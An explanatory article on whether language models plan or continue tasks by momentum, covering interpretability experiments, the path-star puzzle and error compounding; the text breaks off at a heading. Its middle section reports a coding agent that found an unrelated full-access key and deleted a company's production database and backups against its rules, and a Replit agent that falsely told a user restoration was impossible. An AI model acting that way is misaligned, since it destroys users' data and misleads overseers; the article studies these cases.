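# Momentum or planning: how language models pursue a task, and what that means for predicting AI agents

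## How a language model writes and acts, and what counts as planning

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies increasingly run these models as agents. A program puts the model in a loop with tools, so that its text can edit files, send messages or issue commands to a server, and the results come back to it as more text. Most of the time an agent does roughly what its user wanted, but sometimes it does something drastic. For example, a coding agent erased the production database and all the backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026).

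People who build and study agents disagree about what drives such actions. Some hold the momentum view, that a model continues its current task because the text so far makes continuing likely, without a plan. Others reply that a plan written into the text steers what follows, or that models form plans internally before they write anything. The answer affects how well people can predict an agent's next step, and from what evidence. Much of the disagreement is about what writing one word at a time implies, and what researchers mean by a plan.

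### Tokens, sampling and the agent loop

A model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. After "The capital of Texas is", the token "Austin" might get 0.9, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. A surrounding program then picks a token, either by drawing at random according to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one (*Looking beyond the next token*, 2025). The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again.

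A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on its context, which is all the text it can read at that point, including its own earlier output. This process is called autoregressive generation. In ordinary generation, the model cannot delete or change a token it has already written, though it can go on to write that the previous sentence was wrong.

An agent works the same way, except that the surrounding program executes some of its text as commands. Its context opens with instructions, a task and a description of the available tools. When the model writes something in the format of a tool call, such as a command for a server, the program pauses generation, executes the command, appends the output to the context and resumes generation. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer with no tool call in it, or when the program reaches a limit on time or cost. An agent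 fixing a difficult bug may repeat this loop a hundred times, and by then most of its context may consist of its own commands and their results. Even a command that deletes a database is generated token by token, just as a line of verse is.

### Why one token at a time leaves the question open

It is tempting to argue that a system which only ever produces the next token cannot have a plan. The argument fails, and the reason is a piece of elementary probability. For a text of $n$ tokens, the chain rule states that

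$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. In words: the probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The identity holds for any distribution over texts, whatever produced them. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the "chain-rule-of-probability defense": for every way of distributing probability over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly.

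This reveals little about the writer, as a small example shows. Suppose someone has to finish the sentence "Her sister is" and chooses a profession before writing anything, picking accountant with probability 0.2, actuary with 0.1 and banker with 0.7. The writer then adds the matching article and the noun. Over many such sentences, a reader will find "an" three times in ten, and "accountant" will follow "an" two times in three. Multiplying 0.3 by two thirds gives 0.2, the probability with which the writer chose accountant.

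Now consider a second writer, who has no profession in mind. This writer tosses a weighted coin, writes "an" with probability 0.3, and only then looks for a profession that starts with a vowel, picking "accountant" two times in three. Both writers produce the same sentences at the same rates, but the planner chose the noun first and then the article to fit it, while the second writer improvised. In this literature, improvising means choosing each token from local cues, so that the later word stays open until the writer reaches it. To tell the two writers apart, one would have to look inside the process or interfere with it, since no amount of their output would reveal the difference.

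The left-to-right order of the words is also weak evidence about whether a writer plans. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, a 2026 paper on statistical methods, notes that the same factorisation works for any ordering of the variables, so one could describe both writers' sentences starting from the last word. A system may settle on its words in a different order from the one in which it emits them.

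Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, take the point further. They treat the text so far as a state $s$ and the next token $y$ as an action, and show that an ideal next-token predictor gives each token (other than the one that ends the text) a score of the form

$$q(s,y)=r(s,y)+V(s\oplus y).$$

Here $r$ is the immediate worth of the token, $s\oplus y$ is the text with the token added, and $V$ adds up, on a logarithmic scale, the worth of every possible continuation of that text. In the example of the sister's profession, the 0.3 for "an" is exactly 0.2 plus 0.1, the combined probability of the professions that need it. So a perfect predictor's probability for "an" already reflects words that come later. A network might arrive at 0.3 by working out the profession first, or it might have learned from its training text that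 "an" appears about three times in ten in such places.

This describes what a next-token predictor could do in principle. Computing $V$ explicitly takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the text, as Blondel and colleagues note, so a real network can only approximate it. According to *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026), meeting constraints on a whole text, such as rhyme or metre, with exactly the right probabilities is also intractable in general, even when each next-token probability is easy to compute.

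Bachmann and Nagarajan are pessimistic about whether ordinary training teaches a model to look ahead. They worry less about small errors piling up as the model writes, because a model that makes such errors might still have learned a good plan and failed only in carrying it out. (With a one per cent error rate per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is more than 86 per cent.) In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of an answer after seeing the correct tokens before it. To show how this can prevent a model from learning to plan, they built a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step needs foresight. Each later step is the neighbour of the previous correct step, which the model has already been shown, so it can learn to follow a path without learning which one to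 choose. Two different network architectures failed the puzzle in this way. Training the model to predict several tokens at once fixed the problem in some settings.

Blondel and colleagues answer that the best possible solution to the ordinary training objective does look ahead, but is hard to reach. Neither position gives any reason to assume that a particular trained model plans, or that it doesn't. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that models which learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning may face more pressure to plan, because they are trained on whole outcomes, which a badly chosen early token can affect.

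### What passes from one token to the next

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, later steps can use computation from earlier steps as well as the text. This contradicts a subtler argument for momentum, which is that a network might compute something about the future but loses that computation once it produces the next token, and then starts again from the text alone.

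A transformer is a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Attention lets the computation at the current position use activations from all earlier positions, and in practice the program keeps the necessary numbers in memory instead of recomputing them. If the network computed something about the twelfth word while processing the fifth, the computations at positions six to eleven can use it, even though it doesn't appear in the text. Within a run, the network therefore passes forward information from its activations as well as the tokens it emits.

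For a given model, the text determines the activations in this memory. If you clear the memory and feed in the same tokens, the same activations return, apart from rounding. A latent plan is hidden from someone reading the transcript, but it therefore can't change independently of the text. A later position can use an earlier result only in a layer above the one that produced it, so a calculation with more successive steps than the network has layers must pass through written tokens. That gives some reason to expect an agent's longer plans to appear in its text, while plans for the next few words may never appear there.

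### Four explanations for an agent's next action

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes an agent that turns left at a junction. The agent may have compared the two paths, replayed a stored response to a familiar scene, or applied a local rule, and the turn looks the same in each case. The same problem arises when a coding agent, halfway through moving a company's data, issues its next command. Researchers can try to separate four explanations for that command.

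The momentum view is that a model acts by *continuation from context alone*. On this view, forty commands of one kind make a forty-first likely, and nothing in the model represents where the series is going. If this fully explains the model's behavior, changing the history while keeping the task the same should change the action.

*Steering by a written plan* means that a plan in the context, such as a to-do list or a passage of the model's reasoning, directs what comes after it. The plan is itself part of the context, so steering by it is not sharply distinct from momentum. The difference lies in which part of the context determines the agent's behaviour. To test this, someone can edit only the line of the plan that mentions deleting a disk. The plan was steering if the agent's behaviour follows the edit, and was closer to commentary if the agent carries on as before.

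*Latent planning* is planning that a model holds in its activations and does not write out. Identical text gives identical activations, so comparing transcripts alone cannot isolate latent planning. To isolate it, an experimenter has to change the activations while keeping the text the same.

*A trained habit of finishing tasks* is the explanation people most often leave out. Developers reward models in training for completing work, which may give the models a disposition to keep going that requires neither a representation of the end nor any special influence from the recent text. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against the broader idea that a training task describes the thinking it produces, but its comparison with evolution applies here too. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is not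 thinking about either. Similarly, rewards for completion could produce routines that finish tasks without any thought of finishing. One could test for a habit by putting models with different training into the same context and comparing what they do.

The four explanations can be hard to separate. Sion mentions a mechanism from research on learning in which a system stores predictions of where each choice tends to lead. Such a system can choose flexibly without simulating any path at the moment of choice, and it is hard to say whether that is habit or foresight. All four explanations can also be partly true of the same command. A model may write a to-do list out of habit, follow the list because it is in the context, and look a few words ahead internally while phrasing the command. Evidence for one explanation is therefore rarely evidence against the others. In particular, evidence that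 a model plans the end of a sentence does not show that it plans the end of a two-hour job.

### Forward and backward planning

The most careful definitions of planning come from work on single words, where researchers can check them. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) splits planning into two stages. The model first creates an internal representation of a later word or goal (forward planning), then uses it to produce the words that lead up to that word or goal (backward planning). Hanna and Ameisen also require that the representation in the forward stage cause the model to produce the later word. This stricter definition is more useful, as the discussion of probes will show.

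Their main example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should complete with "an accountant". The article comes first, but its form depends on the noun. If the model represents "accountant" internally before it writes the article, and that representation later causes it to write "accountant", the model plans forward. If the same representation also causes it to write "an" instead of "a", the model plans backward. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may well represent Austin by the time it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" next whatever the capital was, so this example gives no sign of backward planning.

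Hanna and Ameisen found such representations in Qwen-3, a family of open models. The representations were features, which are directions in the activations that stand for a recognisable concept. Removing the features for the planned noun made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped models that had wrongly favoured "a". These changes had little effect for nouns that take "a", presumably because "a" is the more common article and the models default to it.

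The "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" mostly through intermediate features concerned with articles, which is some evidence of planning rather than a direct word association. When the researchers froze all the other features so that only the direct influence remained, the effect became much weaker. A sceptic could still say that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. The researchers reply that this explanation is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the models show the same pattern and the verb has to agree with a number the model has yet to write. This reply seems good, though in both cases the model would be planning only a very short way ahead.

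Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn similar ideas into a checklist. They look for a feature that points to a future word, subtract it at an early position and let the model continue writing. They count the behavior as planning only if the subtraction changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the future word, and removes that word from the output. If the feature points to the future word but has an effect only just before that word appears, they call the behavior improvisation. They label a case "can't say" if the future word is already in the prompt or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

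### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations. Researchers run a model on many texts, save the activations at some position, and train the probe to guess, for instance, a word the model will write eight tokens later. If the probe does well on new texts, this shows only that the activations contain information that predicts the word. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict its numbers at any distance, though the model needs no plan to keep counting. The model may also not use the information the probe finds, or the probe may work out the answer itself. Sion found that when a probe can identify the option a model chose, it can sometimes identify the unchosen one by elimination. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since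 another method might have found it.

Steering means changing a model's activations and observing the effect on its output. Maar and colleagues collect questions that call for one answer, say "heart", and others that call for "eye". They average the activations at the question mark within each group, subtract one average from the other, scale the difference by 1.5, and add it at the question mark alone while the model reads a new question. If the answer switches, the activations at the question mark can control a later word. If the article also switches, from "a" to "an", that control extends to the words in between. Steering can mislead because it shows that a model responds to the added direction, not that the model relies on it when left alone. Strong steering may also produce text the model would never otherwise write. Researchers also need to check how far the effect extends. In small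 open models, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that steering at a line break almost always controlled the next token, but the effect faded within the line and did not change the rhyme at the end.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies the activations at a chosen layer and position from the first run, and pastes them into the second. If the output shifts towards what the first prompt would have produced, the pasted activations carried information that the model uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) use different terms for what probing and patching show. A position holds a "planning-compatible" representation if a probe can read the future word there, but it is a "causally active" planning site only if patching there redirects the output.

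Activations at one position can predict what a model will write later without having much effect on it. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. From the activations at the end of the prompt, a probe could often predict which of four common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced those activations, in every layer at once, with activations from the same position in a prompt that had led to a different animal. The animal from the other prompt appeared in fewer than one case in ten, and most of the time the animal did not change. A plan spread over several positions could have survived the swap, but the sentences gave little sign of preparation. One model, for example, wrote of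 "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

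## The deleted company database and the argument it started

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a coding tool that runs a language model as an agent. The fullest account of the deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Crane posted on X the next day.

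### Nine seconds

The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the passwords or keys that programs use to identify themselves. According to Crane, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

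The agent needed an access key to delete anything at Railway. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that key for adding and removing web domains, but it also gave full control of the account. The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. The volume held the live customer data, and Railway kept PocketOS's regular backups in the same place. The request deleted both within nine seconds.

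Crane blamed Railway for issuing keys with unlimited powers. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, though Railway's process for creating a key did not make it obvious which kind to choose. The agent had also used an old route into Railway's systems that deleted data immediately. A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

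PocketOS spent that Saturday running on a three-month-old backup while Crane helped customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway, which keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Early coverage that describes a permanent loss of three months of records, such as Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, is therefore out of date. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

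The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* both give that date, and Crane wrote on Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

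### The confession

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not checked whether the live system shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands and added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this reply as a confession, and so did much of the press.

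The agent wrote this text after the deletion, when it was asked to explain itself. By then its context contained the rules, the command and the request for an explanation. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation of that context, whatever produced the command. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a similar sequence in September, when a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

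The confession could still be true. Anyone with the session log could check whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The agent's statement that it "guessed" is harder to check, because it concerns what the model was computing before the deletion. The model might have reported its reasons accurately, since later computation can draw on activations stored earlier in the run, but nothing in Crane's post shows that it did. The post includes the command and the confession but omits whatever the agent wrote just before the command, which is where a written plan would have been.

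Agents' statements after an accident can also be wrong. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, recounts an earlier case in which an agent made by Replit deleted a user's database and then told the user that restoring it was impossible. The user tried anyway and got the data back. The news item *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* recommends caution about the PocketOS story because some of its details come from the chatbot.

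Railway's account explains the agent's behaviour in two ways, and the known facts fit both. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing something unrelated, which implies that it judged deletion to be a means to an end. Abdelwahab ends the same paragraph by calling the agent a "next word predictor machine" that behaves as such machines do, which suggests that there was nothing to explain beyond word prediction.

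### "Momentum, not intent"

The same disagreement broke out on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The commenters quoted below argued from general knowledge and offered no experiments, but they made most of the arguments that come up when people discuss this subject.

One commenter wrote that language models "absolutely have intent", which is their current task, and that working step by step is a form of reasoning. Another replied, "They have momentum, not intent." On this view, a model does not build a plan internally and then write tokens to achieve it, but is "like an avalanche or a pachinko machine, not an animal". Pachinko is a Japanese arcade game in which a ball bounces down through a field of pins until it lands in a pocket or falls out at the bottom.

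The comparisons are partly right. A pachinko ball can land in the winning pocket without being aimed there, and an agent's commands might likewise produce a result that nothing in the model represented. But the ball responds only to the pin it is touching, while a language model can use its whole context at every step, including an instruction from fifty pages earlier. The avalanche is a slightly better comparison because it accumulates snow as it moves, much as an agent accumulates text as it works.

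Both comparisons fit less well with what the PocketOS agent did when it lacked a key. Snow that meets a wall piles up or spills around it, but the agent searched through files for a way to proceed, and people usually take that sort of persistence as a sign of a goal. A defender of momentum could reply that models learn from text full of engineers who get a "permission denied" message and look for another password, so a search is what tends to come next.

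The same behaviour could come from imitation. But if momentum covers every step that a competent engineer would probably take, it rules out almost nothing. To make the momentum view testable, its proponents have to state in advance which parts of the context most influence what the agent does next (a run of similar commands, for instance) and predict that other parts, such as a stated goal, will matter less.

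Another commenter argued that if models had real intent, it wouldn't be so easy to divert them with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that a model will read. The ease of diverting them shows that a model's goals depend heavily on its context. But the model may still have a goal between diversions, just as a courier with forged orders may carefully plan a route to the wrong address.

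### Does a written plan change anything?

The commenter who had defended intent then made a more modest claim. Once a model writes something that looks like a plan, the most likely next tokens are those that fit the plan. A program that asks the model to plan first therefore gets "the practical functional equivalent of intent".

This argument starts from the momentum view's mechanism and reaches the opposite conclusion. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since in most texts that contain a plan, the plan has some effect on what comes next. The size of that effect has to be measured. People also write plans and abandon them, and a model trained on their writing could learn to do that too. Text in the context evidently doesn't always control what an agent does, since the PocketOS agent had text that should have steered it away from the deletion and went ahead anyway. The rule it later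 quoted mentions "git commands", which manage versions of code, so read literally, it may not have covered a request to Railway.

Another commenter objected that the model also writes its plans and reasoning autoregressively, one token at a time. That is true, but by the chain rule any process that produces text fits this description, including one that plans. The commenter also argued that each new token reduces the model's entire internal state to a single word. This is wrong, because later positions in a transformer can use the activations from earlier positions as well as the words.

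The same commenter concluded that the output "is determined entirely by the prompt and the random initial seed", and so could not involve intent. This explanation omits the trained network, which is where any ability to plan would be. Determinism also doesn't rule out planning. A chess program's move is determined entirely by the position, its code and its random seed, yet the program chooses that move by examining positions many moves ahead.

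The defender of written plans made a better comparison, to a multi-pass assembler, which translates a program into machine instructions. An early line may refer to something further down whose location hasn't been determined yet, so the assembler reads the whole program once to work out the locations and again to write the instructions. Written reasoning gives a model a similar second pass, because the model can work out the end of an answer in its notes and then use that result in the answer's first word.

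Towards the end, someone suggested replacing "intent" with "orientation", meaning that a prompt points the model in some direction and the model is most likely to continue that way. Using this word avoids denying without evidence that the model has internal plans. But the word is too loose to predict much, since an agent oriented towards "fix the credential mismatch" might ask the user, search for a key or delete a volume.

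### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is a prominent defender of the momentum view. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, given while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he compares a language model to a person absorbed in some activity who answers an easy question without thinking. LeCun argues that people normally plan what they will say before they say it, while a language model produces one token after another "without planning the answer".

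LeCun's best-known argument concerns errors. In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposed that each token has some probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

LeCun's lecture slides argue that the probability of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. They call autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

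The formula gives these chances of a fully correct text:

| Length of text | 1 error per 100 tokens | 1 error per 1,000 | 1 error per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |

An agent's session can easily exceed 10,000 tokens. To have a 90% chance of completing a session of that length without an error, the model would have to average no more than about one error per 95,000 tokens.

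The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the text never recovers from an error. LeCun told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption".

Dropping the assumption that errors are permanent makes the largest difference. Suppose a model goes off track on 1 per cent of steps and, once off track, recovers on 10 per cent of steps. Over a long run, departures and recoveries balance, so the model spends ten times as long on track as off it. After 1,000 steps, the probability that it is on track is about 91 per cent. The original formula gives 0.004 per cent because it counts only runs in which nothing went wrong. Miranda proposes checking which curve better fits models that work with a proof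 checker, a program that flags invalid steps. The post gives no measurements yet.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers a more formal version of the compounding argument, but it assumes that later tokens never bring a text closer to the correct one. That assumption fits poorly when an agent runs its tests, sees three failures and corrects the code. It fits better for some individual actions, such as the PocketOS agent's `volumeDelete` call. Until Railway changed its system, nothing the agent could write after that call would have brought the volume back. The 48-hour delay makes this error recoverable, though it doesn't make agents err less often.

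For a given average error rate, more runs are free of errors when errors cluster than when they are independent. Suppose 100 answers of 100 tokens each contain 100 wrong tokens in total. If the wrong tokens are scattered at random, about 37 answers have none. If they come in clumps of ten, they spoil only ten answers and leave 90 clean. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that the formula is, if anything, too optimistic, because one error makes the next more likely. But the formula counts runs with no errors at all, so what happens after the first error cannot change the count. The paper's stronger argument is that the error rate may rise over a long run, as the model gets further from anything it saw in training.

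Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, challenge the assumption of a constant error rate. They point out that models routinely write many coherent pages, and they cite research in which only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If only these "key" tokens carry a serious risk of error, the probability of a correct text is roughly

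$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ is the number of key tokens, and $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. With 90 key tokens in 1,000, a 1 per cent error rate on those and almost none elsewhere, the chance of a correct text rises from 0.004 per cent to about 40 per cent.

That is a big improvement, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with length. If key tokens stay at 9 per cent, a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them, and the chance of getting them all right falls to about 0.01 per cent. To avoid this exponential decline, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, arguing that even a book rests on a limited number of important decisions, but a fixed share of 9 per cent, taken at face value, is evidence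 against this. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

The formula also depends on what counts as an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan state it for tasks with exactly one right response, but most writing tasks have many. In *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant grants that a long text will drift away from the training data but denies that this makes it false or incoherent. Fridman asked LeCun whether training on mostly true text might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun answered that training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. This is a reason to expect failures on unusual prompts, but it doesn't show that failures grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

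None of this has much to do with planning, since a model with a good plan can still slip while carrying it out.

### The path-star puzzle

Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle asks more directly whether training on the next token teaches a model to look ahead. The puzzle is a graph (a set of numbered points joined by arrows) whose paths, or arms, are all equally long. A small example has three arms:

- 5 → 12 → 3 → 8
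- 5 → 7 → 10 → 1
- 5 → 9 → 2 → 6

The model gets the nine arrows in random order (3→8, 5→9, 10→1, 5→12 and so on) rather than laid out like this, followed by the start, 5, and the goal, in this case 1. It has to write the path 5, 7, 10, 1. The numbering changes with every puzzle, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

Starting from 5, nothing nearby distinguishes 7 from 9 or 12. But the puzzle is easy to solve backwards from 1. Only one arrow ends at 1, and it comes from 10. Only one ends at 10, and it comes from 7, which has an arrow from 5. So the first step is 7. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that predicting this one token seems simple but requires as many steps of lookahead as the arm is long.

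Ordinary training shows the model the correct path so far, which makes every step but the first easy to predict. The model can predict 10 just by finding the arrow that starts at 7, and 1 by finding the arrow that starts at 10. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was watching its trainer for the cue to stop.

The cheat also makes the backward method harder to learn. If the model had to work out the whole path unaided, every token in it would push training towards that method. Because the model can predict the later tokens with the cheat, only the first token still pushes training that way, and it provides very little information about how to find the method. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduces the failure. The trained model memorises the first step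 for the puzzles in its training set. On a new puzzle, it picks one of the start's neighbours at random and then follows that arm correctly to the end.

In the example, the model reaches the goal one time in three. The other two times it writes something like 5, 12, 3, 8, which follows real arrows but ends in the wrong place. The usual training statistics would hardly reveal this. If each arm had twenty steps, the model would predict about 97 per cent of tokens correctly when given the correct path so far, but on its own it would still reach the wrong end two times in three.

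This is closer to the pachinko machine than anything in the forum discussion. The ball bounces at random off the first pin and then runs down a groove. But the cause lies in what training rewarded. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), models that learned to predict several future tokens at once solved the same puzzle, while ordinary next-token training failed. The researchers also built a version in which the path forks again along the way, so that the previous correct step no longer gives away the next one. Without that cheat, ordinary training began to teach planning, though predicting several tokens still worked better, so the cheat seems to explain only part of the failure.

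Training models to predict several tokens isn't a reliable fix either. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested small transformers on puzzles with three or five arms of length three or five. On the largest puzzles, with five arms of length five, the models trained to predict several tokens failed. Only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved every test puzzle. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also found that several of these multi-token methods made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token.

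Most of these experiments use tiny networks trained only on graphs. They show that next-token training can fail to teach lookahead even when the task is easy, but not whether a large commercial model, trained on a vast range of text and then on completing tasks, also lacks lookahead.

### How far a model can look ahead without writing

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested larger models on the puzzle. They asked only for the first step, so there were no later tokens to cheat on, and they varied the length of the arms. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch on next-token prediction, learned to solve arms of length three, as in the example above. This contradicts the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, probably in part because the model couldn't cheat. The small model failed abruptly at length four, and adding layers didn't help.

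Much larger models got only a little further. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached length five after training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. To count as reaching a length, a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms.

These results bear on another argument against planning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies automated planning, has argued that a model that spends the same time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own, because some problems need far more computation than others. LeCun makes the same argument in the Fridman interview. The computation behind an answer is the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer, whether the question is trivial or has no solution.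 If a model must answer in one word whether fifty deliveries can all arrive before noon, it makes a single pass through its layers, just as it would if asked whether Paris is in France.

This argument is basically right for a one-word answer, and the depth limits are what one would expect if it mattered in practice. Attention does more computation as the context grows, but the number of successive layers stays fixed. The argument is weaker as a claim about what a model can do overall. By LeCun's own arithmetic, total computation grows with the number of tokens, so a model can do more computation on a hard problem by writing more before it answers. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search, the models solved arms of length twenty, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

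LeCun answers that searching through written text is "horribly inefficient", and that a better system would refine an abstract version of its answer before putting anything into words. He may be right, but he is now objecting that such planning is inefficient, which is no reason to think it impossible.

The depth limits depend on training as well as the number of layers. Models that Xu and colleagues trained on arms of length five could also handle lengths six to eight, but models trained on those longer lengths never did better than guessing. The network could carry out the longer search, but training only on the final answer at those lengths didn't lead it to discover the method. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of short and long searches, looked ahead at least 15 steps in a single pass.

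When the large models failed on arms longer than those they had trained on, they usually named a point on the correct arm. They had traced the arm back from the goal but stopped before reaching the first step. A model with no lookahead would have spread its wrong answers across all the arms. For an agent like the one at PocketOS, this suggests that a few steps of a plan could fit inside the computation for a single token, while a plan for a long job would more likely have to be worked out in the text.

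## How an agent's own history pulls its next moves

The momentum view predicts that changing an agent's history will change its next action even when the task stays the same. Several groups have tested this since 2025 and found effects large enough to ruin an agent's work, though some models are largely unaffected.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The simplest demonstration uses a task that requires no planning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between -99 and 99 to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If "apple" stood for 12 and "chair" for -5, a model given "apple" and then "chair" had to answer 12 and then 7.

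Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But Qwen3-32B, an open model and the best of the first group, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without written reasoning. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The compounding-error formula can't explain that fall because it uses a constant error rate.

Long texts may be harder to handle, or the mistakes already in the text may make new ones more likely. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a model that correctly added 12 to a wrong total was still marked right.

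With an error-free history, small models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, which suggests that length itself causes them some difficulty. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But the more errors the researchers put into the history, the worse models of every size did, and the largest were no less affected than the others. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning.

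They connect it to in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A model that sees five correct translations infers that it should translate correctly, and the same mechanism may lead it to produce another wrong sum after seeing fifty of them. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which would explain why being larger doesn't protect them.

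Reasoning models did not show the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before each answer were about equally accurate on turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two explanations. Training on successful outcomes may have weakened the models' tendency to produce the most likely continuation of the text. Or the models may have avoided the effect because the program deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approach each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

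The other experiments don't settle which explanation is right. Ordinary models prompted to write out their steps still made more errors after an error-filled history, so writing out steps alone is not enough. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped ordinary models without retraining, so removing history can be enough in this task. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

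Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent tests that are more realistic than addition. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world). These figures are rough because the researchers looked for agents that kept repeating mistakes, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it never understood the task.

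### Conversational inertia

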